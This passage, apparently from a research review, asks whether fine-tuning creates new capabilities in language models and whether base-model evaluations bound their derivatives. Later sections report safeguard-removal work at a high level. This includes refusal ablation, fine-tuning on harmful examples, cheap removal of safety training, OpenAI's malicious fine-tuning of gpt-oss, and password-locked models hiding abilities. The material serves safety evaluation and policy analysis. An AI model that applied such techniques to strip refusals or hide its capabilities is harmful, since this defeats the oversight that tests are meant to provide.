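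The joining rule also limited what the trained model could do. In another task, the model had to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string, and the rule took the longer of the runs in the string's two halves. This rule gave the wrong label whenever a run across the join was longer than both. When that run was three symbols longer than the longest run in either half, the trained model's accuracy was close to zero.

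Imitating examples of combined skills can also teach a model only the combinations in those examples. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions that link a memorised fact to one in the prompt. After SFT on such questions, the model was 90% accurate on familiar types of link but only 18% accurate on questions involving a relation missing from the training questions. SFT on the two skills separately, followed by reinforcement learning on the combination, did consistently better on those unfamiliar questions. The researchers describe reinforcement learning as a synthesiser of new skills, but the model trained on the separate skills already answered 24% of the unfamiliar questions correctly before reinforcement learning, so it had plenty of successes to learn from.

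Learned combinations also vary in how well they extend to problems longer than those in training. *Composition-RL (2026)* trained models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on pairs of chained maths problems. The 4-billion-parameter model then reached 69% accuracy on chains of three, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning. In *Composition Collapse (2026)*, training on problems with two and four steps improved results by 20 percentage points on six-step problems but by only 7 on eight-step problems. Adding eight-step problems to the training largely removed this weakness on longer problems.

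### Is a new combination a new capability?

The definitions of capability give more conflicting answers about composition than about the bus. Fine-tuning most clearly creates a new capability under the accessible support definition. The rewriting model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts each, but after fine-tuning it could solve such problems in 16 attempts, so the set of problems it could solve within 1,024 attempts had grown.

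On Greenblatt's definition, a model already has a capability if a reasonable prompt can elicit it. A prompt telling the model to evaluate the innermost function first seems reasonable, because it explains the procedure without computing anything. If that prompt were enough to make Llama handle nested functions, Llama would have had the capability before fine-tuning. The grid programs have no equivalent prompt, because naming the right building blocks would reveal most of the answer.

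Jain's definition is hard to apply here. A model that ignores the outer function presumably doesn't compute the combined result anywhere in its activations. But a trained model that writes out each intermediate string may not compute that result until it has almost finished writing, so trying to read the result from the activations on the prompt could fail for both models.

The combination is hardly new when measured by program length. A few lines of code can prompt the starting model for g(x), then prompt it again for f of the answer. A short program could also try every pair of building blocks for the grid task, but that takes far more computation.

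Those who call this creation can argue that otherwise almost nothing would be new. Every formal proof is a sequence of steps that follow a few inference rules. If having the parts means having the whole, a model that knows those rules already has a proof of every provable theorem, and the concept of a capability is as useless for testing as if it included every output with a probability above zero. Knowing which steps to take, and in what order, is what distinguishes a good mathematician. The rewriting game supports this view, because two models that had seen about the same number of contractions developed very different abilities from the same reinforcement learning.

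Those who call it reweighting can reply that reinforcement learning worked in these experiments only when the starting model already solved some training problems or the researchers had supplied combined examples. It also tended not to teach models methods they lacked. Krishnamurthy and colleagues taught one model only to work forwards, which makes it hard to find an unknown starting number from a known result. On long problems of this kind, the model scored 10.7% before reinforcement learning and 11.0% after, little better than guessing among 11 numbers. A model that had already learned to work both forwards and backwards reached 94%, mostly by learning when to use each method.

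The reply is right about how learning starts, because a model needs some success on an easy combination before reinforcement learning can do anything. But it doesn't settle how far learning can go. Even if each update only reweights what the model has just sampled, thousands of updates across many problems may enable it to solve harder problems that no realistic amount of sampling from the original model would have solved.

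A base model's failures on the hardest problems give little indication of what reinforcement learning could achieve, since the rewriting model failed on all of those too. The base model's success rate on the simplest problems that combine the same parts is more informative, but measuring it takes a large sample. Gemma failed all 9,600 attempts at the test problems, and the first hint that it would learn came from 128,000 attempts at the training problems.

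## What does it take to teach a model what its pretraining left out?

The experiments on composition mostly gave a model the parts of a solution and tested whether training could combine them. Practice helps much less when a part is missing, as with Qu's models that had learned only one of the two operations. The missing part then has to come from outside the model, for example from new text or a stronger model's solutions. Several groups have measured how much a model needs, and their estimates range from about 100,000 tokens to several times the computation used to train the original model, partly because they measured different things.

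### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Yue and colleagues had found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved fewer problems than their base models when both had many attempts. They ran the same test on a distilled model, which DeepSeek had made by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics, on long solutions written by its reasoning model R1. The distilled model solved many more problems than the base model at every number of attempts tested, while a version trained with reinforcement learning did not.

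One reason is that imitation doesn't need the learner to find the solution first. Suppose the learner gives the right next token a probability p, and z is the score that the softmax function turns into p. Imitating a demonstration raises log p. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for the right token raises the expected reward, which is p itself. The slopes with respect to z are

imitation: 1 − p

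reinforcement learning: p(1 − p)

Training on a demonstration reinforces a token twice as strongly as reinforcement learning does on average when the model gives that token a probability of 0.5, and a million times as strongly when the probability is one in a million. This is because reinforcement learning can reward the token only when the model samples it. GRPO scales up the reward for rare successes, but only after the model has produced one.

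Yue and colleagues tested only one distilled model, so the result needs repeating. The models also got equal numbers of attempts but perhaps not equal amounts of computation, since a model trained on R1's long solutions probably writes more per attempt. Still, the result agrees with Venhoff and colleagues' experiments, in which steering recovered far less of the gain from distillation than of the gain from reinforcement learning. Together, the two findings make a fairly good case that distillation supplies something the base model lacked.

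If that is right, what a fine-tuned model can do depends on the available teachers as well as on its base model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) puts open-weight models only six to twelve months behind closed ones. Someone improving an old 7-billion-parameter model can therefore download a teacher far stronger than any that existed when the old model came out. The student's size presumably limits how much it can learn, but Yue and colleagues' comparison doesn't measure that limit.

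### Removing knowledge before pretraining

Nobody knows exactly what a web-trained model has missed, so O'Brien and colleagues chose what to leave out. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on biology related to biological weapons. These topics are proxies for dangerous knowledge, close to it but fairly harmless themselves.

Their filter first checks each document for terms from an automatically generated list. If a document contains at least two, a small classifier determines whether to remove it. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document with at least two terms, which was about 8% of the main training set and 9% of a smaller, more specialised set used at the end of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

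WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice benchmark the researchers used, can overstate what a model knows, because always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%. They therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868. They also made a version with 1,076 questions that never shows the model the options together, and measured the probability the model assigned to each option. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on subjects other than biology did not decline overall.

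The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 24,000 documents of the kind they had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after pretraining could withstand.

The most useful result for the question of what fine-tuning can create is that further training undoes those later safeguards more easily than it undoes filtering. O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps or fewer can consistently undo the safeguards. In their own tests, even fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text, which teaches a model little about the hidden subject, quickly undid them but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. We would expect this if a later safeguard is a wrapper over knowledge that stays in the weights, as in Jain and colleagues'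 experiments, while a filtered model still has to learn the missing facts.

In absolute terms, O'Brien and colleagues call 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens "not a very large amount". That is about 0.055% of the models' pretraining tokens, and each run took about 17 hours on two GPUs. They point out that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. They expect good data to be the bigger obstacle, since creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material may be much harder to assemble. But nobody has measured how the effort put into such data affects what a model learns from it.

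Filtering also removes only the facts, so the model can still use them if it gets them another way. The filtered models did well when a question came with a paper's abstract containing the answer, much as Raghavendra and colleagues' models could use recent news in the prompt. A derivative of a filtered model may therefore be able to answer such questions with a search tool and no retraining, if the information is easy to find.

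Filtering also seems to work less well on tendencies than on facts. In other studies, models trained on data with toxic text removed were sometimes easier to provoke than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can be rude or comply with a harmful request without any precise knowledge, while a scientific fact comes from a small set of documents. Their experiments don't test this explanation directly, but it fits the view that fine-tuning can bring out a tendency with little training but has to teach a fact the model lacks.

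### Training against a subject during pretraining

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) asked whether an unwanted subject becomes harder to teach a model if its developers train the model against that subject as well as filtering it out of the data. They used medicine as a stand-in and pretrained models of four sizes on web text with the most medical fifth removed. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, making the model worse at predicting them.

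They then fine-tuned each model on biomedical papers from PubMed and counted how many tokens it needed before it could predict other PubMed text as well as a model pretrained without filtering. For comparison, they also applied RMU to the filtered models. RMU is an unlearning method that scrambles a pretrained model's internal representation of a subject.

| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering and suppression | Suppression relative to filtering |
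|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13M tokens | 0.17M | 0.39M | 3.1× |
| 224 million | 0.12M | 0.17M | 0.47M | 4.1× |
| 521 million | 0.12M | 0.16M | 1.58M | 13.5× |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10M | 0.15M | 2.09M | 20.4× |

In the largest model, unlearning after pretraining increased the number of tokens needed for relearning by about 50,000, while suppression during pretraining increased it by about two million. The model's ability to predict general text barely declined, but its answers on biology, the most closely related subject the researchers wanted to keep, became somewhat worse than with filtering alone.

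The advantage grows with model size, which would be encouraging if the trend continued. But the researchers pretrained each model only once and used a weaker suppression setting for the largest model. They also caution that the trend may not hold for bigger models or for truly hazardous knowledge.

Even after a twentyfold increase, the amount of fine-tuning needed can be small. Two million tokens is 0.010% of the tokens used to pretrain the largest model, as Glarou and Jaggi note, and every model they tested caught up with the unfiltered one within the fine-tuning budget.

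Training on 100,000 tokens was enough to undo filtering alone here, while O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted hundreds of millions. This is probably mostly because the two studies measured different things. The filter had removed a fifth of some 20 billion tokens, so 100,000 tokens of medical papers can't have replaced more than a tiny part of the medical facts it took out. The model more likely picked up the vocabulary and style of medical papers, which can improve its predictions a great deal without teaching it much medicine.

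The tests with medical questions support this reading. Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning their largest model on up to 0.08% as many tokens as it saw in pretraining, about eight times what it needed to catch up on PubMed text. The suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the model with filtering alone. The 20-fold figure therefore applies only to matching a prediction score. Relearning medicine probably takes a good deal more fine-tuning, but this experiment doesn't measure how much.

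### How much exposure reinforcement learning needs

If someone has no suitable text to train a model on and can only check its answers, the model must already have learned enough to get some right. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tried to measure how much is enough. They controlled all the data they gave their models by generating arithmetic word problems from diagrams of how the quantities depend on each other. The same calculation could then be about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school.

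The researchers pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens. In the pretraining data, one kind of story appeared in problems with 2 to 20 arithmetic operations. Another kind appeared only in problems with two operations, and the researchers varied how common it was. They then trained all the models with reinforcement learning on 200,000 problems of up to 20 operations, half of which used the rarer kind of story.

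When the rare stories made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the model's skills to them. At 1%, it worked even for problems with 20 operations. The researchers counted a problem as solved only if every step was correct in at least one of 128 attempts, so lucky answers can't explain the difference.

This is striking because the models that failed could already do the arithmetic in other stories. The 1% was about 100 million tokens in this experiment, and a larger model might need either the same share of its pretraining data or the same number of tokens. For a model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, the same share would be 150 billion tokens about a topic, which few specialised subjects can have, while 100 million tokens would be less than a thousandth of a percent of the data. We can't tell which it would need from this experiment, because the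 size of the pretraining set never changed. The experiment also doesn't show whether a small number of examples added after pretraining would work as well.

In another experiment, the models saw problems with 2 to 10 operations in pretraining. The results of reinforcement learning then depended on how hard the practice problems were:

- With practice on 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve in 128 attempts, pass@128 rose even on problems with 15 to 20. The largest gain was 42 points.
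- With practice on 17 to 20 operations, where the base model almost never succeeded, the gains largely vanished.
- On problems with 2 to 10 operations, no kind of practice improved pass@128, although pass@1 rose.

Zhang and colleagues think this explains why Yue and colleagues found no new abilities in mathematics while Yuan and colleagues found some with nested string functions. Base models cover ordinary maths problems well, so pass@k has little room to rise. That is plausible for easy benchmarks, but less so for the olympiad-level problems in Yue and colleagues' longer experiment. The base model left many of those unsolved, and reinforcement learning still didn't help.

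They also compared reinforcement learning alone with a mixture that used the same total compute but devoted part of it to ordinary next-token training on problems of 11 to 14 operations. The mixture scored 10.8 points higher on the hardest problems. Developers of large models now use a similar mixture.

### When the later training is the larger part

Mid-training is a stage between pretraining and the training that turns a model into an assistant. The model continues to predict the next token, but on a selected mix of text that often emphasises mathematics, code and science. *PRISM* (2026), a study by Bharat Runwal and colleagues at IBM, tested it on open base models with 3 to 24 billion parameters, using about 27 billion tokens. That is little compared with pretraining but about 36,000 times as much as LIMA's 1,000 examples. IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI’s reasoning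 power* gives these scores on MATH500:

| | Base model | After mid-training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3-8B | 16.9% | 75.5% | 79.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6% | 43.1% | 64.6% |
| Nemotron-H-8B | 66.6% | 61.6% | 83.0% |

Not all of this is new ability. The Granite base model's answers averaged only 120 tokens, compared with 2,254 after mid-training, and a good prompt might have made it write out more steps without further training. Nemotron already wrote longer answers before mid-training and scored slightly worse after it, but then improved a lot with reinforcement learning.

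The science results are better evidence that mid-training adds knowledge. Models that received science data in mid-training scored 17 to 28 points higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, than models that received the same data only in later fine-tuning. Adding science to reinforcement learning barely changed overall scores.

Mid-training changed the weights 370 to 580 times as much as reinforcement learning did, but the size of a change doesn't measure how much a model learned. *PRISM* compared mid-training with and without science data. Granite's weights moved almost equally far in both cases (0.175 and 0.177 on the study's scale), yet its GPQA-Diamond scores after reinforcement learning were very different.

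Despite its name, fine-tuning can take several times as much compute as training the original model. The code editor company Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with 1.04 trillion parameters from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Moonshot confirmed this in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor vice president said that only about a quarter of the final model's compute came from Kimi K2.5. That would mean Cursor spent about three times as much compute on the model as Moonshot had. For the next version, which started from the same Kimi checkpoint, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that additional training made up 85% of the compute, or between five and six times the original amount.

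Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5 in two stages, first continued pretraining on mostly code and then reinforcement learning on realistic tasks in Cursor's own software. On CursorBench, a private benchmark drawn from Cursor engineers' real work, the score rose from 36.0% for Kimi K2.5 to 61.3% for Composer 2. Kimi K2.5 could evidently already work as a coding agent, so it was not strictly a base model.

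Some of the gain may come from Composer 2's familiarity with Cursor's tools. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests fixing bugs in public code, Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% in Cursor's set-up and Composer 2 scored 73.7%. But Kimi K2.5 scored 73.0% in its developer's own test, so the set-up could account for nearly the whole difference. The improvement on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, is harder to explain this way. Composer 2 scored 61.7%, while Kimi K2.5 scored 47.3% in Cursor's set-up and 50.8% in its developer's test.

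During reinforcement learning, Composer 2's best score over several attempts rose along with its average score. Cursor concludes that the training was "not merely reweighting a fixed pool of reasoning paths". The result goes against the decline that Yue and colleagues found, and it comes from a much larger model and a broader set of tasks. But the scores were tracked only after continued pretraining, so they don't show what the base model, Kimi K2.5, could have done with more attempts.

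The effects of continued pretraining and reinforcement learning are hard to separate. Cursor gave a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of continued pretraining, followed by the same reinforcement learning. The better the model had become at predicting code, the more reward it earned after a fixed number of reinforcement learning steps. The new knowledge from continued pretraining apparently made reinforcement learning more effective, and Zhang and colleagues found the same in their small models.

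Composer may be unusual in how much its developer has disclosed about compute. SemiAnalysis, a research firm covering chips and AI, says that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that later training alone drove 18 months of improvement. OpenAI keeps such details private, but if this outside claim is correct, models with very different abilities came from one base. In a November 2026 talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, the researcher Nathan Lambert said more broadly that the resources needed for complete post-training at the frontier are making it as inaccessible as pretraining was in early 2023.

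Later training can also take a larger share of the money than of the compute. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI, a research group, assumes that pretraining uses 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed and reinforcement learning only 5% to 20%, because in reinforcement learning the model spends much of its time generating attempts. At the midpoints, 25% and 12.5%, the same number of calculations takes twice as long in reinforcement learning. A developer who divides the calculations equally between the two would therefore spend two thirds of the chip time on reinforcement learning.

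## Does testing a base model set a ceiling for the models made from it?

Testers have to judge a model before anyone has spent money on turning it into something else. The institute imagined at the start, which found that a public model could do little to help with cyberattacks, would like its result to cover derivatives that don't exist yet. It would need an argument like this:

1. The test found the most that anyone can get the base model to do.
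2. Fine-tuning only reweights what the base model can already produce.
3. Reweighting can't raise performance above the level that the test measured.

If all of this is true, no model made from the base model can do better than the test result. Most of the research on fine-tuning is about whether it only reweights existing capabilities. But even if it does, the institute's test may not set a ceiling, because reweighting alone can push a model past a danger threshold.

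### Reliability is part of the danger

Suppose the institute classes a model as dangerous if it completes a certain attack in at least half of its attempts. The base model completes it in 2%, so it isn't classed as dangerous. As in the earlier example of reweighting, training could raise that rate to 75%. The resulting model would then be classed as dangerous, although it does nothing that the base model didn't occasionally do.

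A test with 100 attempts would probably have given a warning, since it had an 87% chance of catching at least one success. How worrying a rare success is depends on whether an attacker can fail many times first. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) tested gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025, on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden string. It estimates that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of those at a professional level. Someone searching public source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't. If training made the rare success reliable, the live system would be at risk too.

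The problem is worse for long tasks because small gains at each step multiply, as they do with combined skills. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time rarely completes ten steps, but at 95% per step it usually does.

| Success rate per step | Ten-step task | Fifty-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.8% | one in 56 million |
| 95% | 60% | 7.7% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

A model that gets each step right 70% of the time would fail every attempt at the fifty-step task in any affordable test. Raising that rate to 99% is still reweighting, because the model already does each step correctly more often than not. A tester would learn more from scoring the steps separately than from thousands of attempts at the whole task.

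The table assumes that steps are independent and that one mistake ruins the attempt. Real agents can sometimes notice a mistake and try again. If a checker catches every error and allows one retry per step, a 70% success rate per step rises to 91% (1 − 0.3²) without any training, and the ten-step task succeeds 39% of the time.

In Yue and colleagues' longest training run, the base model scored 10.2% on one attempt and 69.1% with 256 attempts, while the derivative scored 28.3% on one attempt. The base model's one-attempt score was therefore not a ceiling for the derivative's. Its 256-attempt score would have held as a ceiling, but it is more than twice what the derivative achieved, and a regulator who relied on such figures would treat many harmless models as dangerous.

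The fix also fails for multiple-choice tests, which are common in biology. Ten random guesses among four options include the right one 94% of the time, so a score over many attempts doesn't measure knowledge.

### What a test can miss

Even with an accurate account of fine-tuning, we couldn't infer a ceiling from a test that missed some of what the original model could do. Researchers couldn't bring out the hidden abilities of some password-locked models with any method they tried. With ordinary models, the more common problem is that testers examine the version trained to refuse harmful requests. The released gpt-oss scored zero on one set of written biology questions because it always refused. After Wallace and colleagues trained it not to refuse and trained it further on biology, it scored above their human expert baseline of about 20%.

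Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much capability refusals hide in models of different sizes. They used two methods to remove the safeguards from instruction-tuned Llama-3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The first was fine-tuning, which needed as few as 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. The second, refusal ablation, involves no training and instead finds a direction in the activations that is linked to refusing, then edits the weights so that the network no longer writes anything along it. They didn't apply refusal ablation to the largest model.

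Nobody has a public benchmark of truly dangerous questions with expert answers, and publishing one would itself be risky. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore used a substitute:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is measured on WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice benchmark that O'Brien and colleagues used, and compliance is the share of openly dangerous biology requests that the model answers. Accuracy rose from about 55% in the smallest model to about 85% in the largest, and it hardly changed when the safeguards were removed. Compliance was typically below 5% with safeguards and as high as 95% without them. The combined score stayed below 0.05 at nearly every size in the original models, but it grew with size once the safeguards were removed. The difference between the scores with and without safeguards is called the safety gap, and Qwen-2.5 models showed the same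 pattern.

The absolute scores are hard to interpret. A model that guessed among four options and answered 95% of dangerous requests would score 0.24 without any relevant knowledge. Always choosing the longest option gets 46% on the full WMDP-Bio, so the smallest Llama's 55% may reflect very little biology. The trend is more trustworthy, although it comes from only two model families. It is essentially the usual increase in knowledge with model size, which the refusals had hidden. Testing the released version is therefore most misleading for the largest models.

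This mistake is easy to avoid, because testers can remove the refusals first. For Claude Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic tested several snapshots without safeguards as well as the version it planned to release.

Fine-tuning can also make a model's safety scores misleading. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small instruction-tuned models on harmless tasks, including multiple-choice questions. Some of the models then answered harmful requests with a single letter, and an automatic safety classifier marked many of these useless answers as unsafe. A tester relying only on the classifier would have mistaken a broken model for a dangerous one. This kind of error probably doesn't explain the safety gap. Fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of the models' answers to harmless questions by 10 to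 30 percentage points, but refusal ablation raised compliance and left quality about the same.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, conclude that a released model's evaluation doesn't transfer to its derivatives, because safeguards are weak. They cite work in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for under $200. A model can pass its tests and still have derivatives that would fail them, and nothing ensures that anyone tests the derivatives before people use them. Toh and Jain therefore want developers to keep the weights of the most capable models private.

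They are right about refusals, but their evidence is about what models tend to do, which a test on a version without safeguards would already account for. Whether a capability result transfers depends on how much ability further training can add, and the studies they cite don't measure that. So their claim that an evaluation of the base model "says little about its derivatives" is too strong for tests designed to find the most a model can do.

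### What training and tools can add

The claim that fine-tuning only reweights existing capabilities is false for models that learn from a stronger model or from documents their base model never saw, and doubtful for models that learn to combine skills. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) that people can get around limits on a model's capabilities by adding knowledge through fine-tuning or while the model is in use.

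Adding knowledge during use changes no weights, so a test that covers only training would miss it. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues surveyed ways of improving a finished model, such as teaching it to use tools, prompting it better, or picking the best of several answers. For each one, they estimated how much training compute would have produced the same gain on a benchmark. The estimate was more than five times the original amount for most techniques, and more than 20 times for some. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

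Those figures are now mainly of historical interest. Developers have since built many of these techniques into their own training, so outsiders may be able to improve a recent model less. They can improve a raw base model much more, and testers should say which kind of model their result applies to.

### A ceiling with stated limits

A tester can still make a narrower but useful claim about a model's capability ceiling under stated limits. For example, the tester might claim that nobody with 10,000 expert-written examples, $5 million of computing, a browser, a terminal and 100 attempts per task can bring this model above 40% on a given test. A derivative that scored 45% within those limits would refute the claim, and the tester can hire people to try to make one.

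The limits will usually exceed the tester's own budget, so the tester has to extrapolate, and the result is uncertain. In Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments on mathematics and coding, ten times the data multiplied accuracy by between 1.10 and 1.59, depending on the model and the task. A team that reaches 30% with 1,000 examples should therefore expect between 33% and 48% with 10,000, so a ceiling of 40% could be too low.

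Many people also fine-tune a public model, and the best result any of them gets is the real ceiling. If scores from independent training runs have a standard deviation of five points, the best of 100 runs will on average score about 12.5 points above a typical one. A developer who makes one careful attempt should allow for this gap.

The tester can check whether a safety margin is large enough by looking at older models. They could apply the same procedure to 20 models whose weights have been public for a year, predict a ceiling for each, and compare it with the performance of the model's best derivative. If no derivative exceeded its predicted ceiling, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next prediction fails would be about 14%. That is modest assurance for a catastrophic risk, but it would be better evidence than someone's judgment that the margin is large enough. People must also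 have seriously tried to improve the models on the subject in question, since otherwise the ceilings may have held only because nobody tried to exceed them.

Such a ceiling also needs a date, because the same $5 million will buy more computing later and the attacker will be able to use teacher models that didn't exist when the developer ran the test. The developer can repeat the test and withdraw a hosted model if necessary, but can't withdraw weights that have already been published.

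### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to make the kind of derivative it feared, a process that Wallace and colleagues call malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, data on the dangerous subject and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to train such a model from scratch. They worked on a nearly finished version of the 120-billion-parameter model, which was far from a base model because it had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning.

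They began with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. This brought refusals close to zero without lowering the model's general abilities. For biology, they then trained the model on existing and specially made data to answer questions with a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and kept the professional-level ones for the final test.

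The biology training raised scores substantially on many of the benchmarks, partly because the model had stopped refusing. On OpenAI's benchmarks, the trained model scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one test and lower on the rest. In outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with browsing. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had made training data specifically for this.

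On the professional hacking challenges, any gain from the training was within the margin of error. Every version of gpt-oss scored at or below o3. None of the models, including o3, completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The researchers also tried fine-tuning the model on successful solutions by a precursor to o3 and having it choose among several possible next actions. Neither method raised the score by more than four percentage points. Most failures had little to do with cybersecurity. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools or abandoned promising approaches.

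Wallace and colleagues conclude that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available in open models but wouldn't substantially advance them. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

The comparison with other open models is fairly convincing. OpenAI trained gpt-oss for the worst case but did not do the same with the rival models, which should have made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. But Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could each pass such a comparison by being only slightly more capable than the last, and together add up to a large change.

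The comparison with o3 is less reassuring. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. A derivative about as good as o3 would therefore be below that level too, but the study doesn't measure by how much. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, and had released it less than three weeks before gpt-oss.

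How much a better-equipped attacker could add is also uncertain. Part of the evidence that more biology data wouldn't help much is a comparison with o4-mini, another OpenAI model. OpenAI had cut several of the biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining by about half, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, whose data had not been cut this way. This suggests that restoring those datasets to full size would gain little. The comparison is much weaker evidence about the effect of putting back the hazardous documents that a separate filter had removed, which Wallace and colleagues list among the changes that might produce further gains.

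The cybersecurity training set was small, with only 264 challenges, and none involved a previously unknown flaw in real software. The agent also had only basic tools. Other researchers have improved results with software that tracks progress and delegates parts of a task to other agents. Since gpt-oss failed so often at managing its time and tools, such software might help it considerably.

An attacker could also find better teachers now. The strongest teacher in the cybersecurity experiments was a precursor to o3, which was itself well below High in that field. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, describes a model that meets the "Critical" threshold, one level above High. With the right tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Its safeguards may make it hard for an attacker to collect its solutions,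 and gpt-oss may be too small to learn everything in them. Even so, a test from August 2025 doesn't cover attackers with teachers this strong.

The study by Wallace and colleagues is still the best example here of testing a ceiling directly, because they trained the derivative model instead of inferring its abilities from the original. Its weakness is that it has no safety margin, since they list reasons why an attacker might do better but don't estimate how much better.

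### How companies treat fine-tuning in their tests

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep the weights of their leading models private. Outsiders can fine-tune these models only through a service the company controls or by stealing the weights, so the companies' safety frameworks deal mostly with versions the company makes itself. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of at least 12 companies. Seven of the policies, including those from all three of these companies, address capability elicitation.

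OpenAI noted in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, that fine-tuning for a particular field might bring out more of a model's capabilities. After the company revised the framework in April 2025, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler complained that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (Fortune, 2025). The gpt-oss study came out four months later, so OpenAI was still running such tests when it considered them necessary.

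OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which explains how the company meets its legal duties, rejects the simple ceiling argument. OpenAI treats a one-time elicitation attempt as a lower bound on what a model may do in the real world, because elicitation methods and the software around models keep improving. Its policy is to add safety margins, and it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. But the framework also uses evaluations to help rule out that a model has reached a threshold. A lower bound can do that only with a margin for everything the test missed, and OpenAI doesn't give the margin's size. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026.

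Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the most explicit procedure for later versions of a model. The company fully assesses a model before its first external release. After a post-training run, it uses general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size and origin to check whether the new version is materially more capable. A later version gets another full assessment only if it is more capable and the difference could undermine the reasons for considering its risks acceptable.

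This procedure is sensible as long as general benchmarks reveal the change. A derivative trained on a narrow dangerous subject might score the same on all of them as it did before that training. Google DeepMind may also run light versions of its dangerous-capability tests at this point, which would reduce the problem, but the framework doesn't require them.

For the full assessment, Google DeepMind tries to give the model suitable tools, computing time and other enhancements, so that the result also covers systems that people will probably build with it. It sets alert thresholds to give warning before a model can reach a critical level between assessments. In its framework, Google DeepMind also acknowledges that others may work harder than its testers to bring out a model's capabilities, except in AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try significantly harder.

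According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's earlier testing rules included spending 1% of compute on elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer below the danger threshold. In October 2024 the company replaced both with general requirements that testers match the effort expected of potential attackers and informally estimate what further research would add. It also said that it would repeat its full assessment after six months of accumulated post-training improvements, instead of three.

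Anthropic dropped the numbers on the grounds that specific methods can go out of date and that nobody could predict precisely how large the buffer should be. This is fair, because if the sixfold buffer referred to training compute, one of the better techniques in Davidson's survey would have exceeded it alone, by improving performance as much as a 20-fold increase in training compute would. But the change made compliance harder to check, since an outsider can verify that a company kept to a sixfold buffer but can hardly tell whether it matched the effort of an imagined attacker.

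Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the version in force from July 2026 doesn't specify how much fine-tuning a capability test should include. It requires a report every three to six months with evidence about the capabilities of the company's models. It also requires a separate analysis when Anthropic publicly deploys a significantly more capable model. For the most serious risks, the policy recommends that developers make a case that also covers stolen and modified weights. These provisions allow good tests of derivatives, but the details depend on what Anthropic puts in each report.

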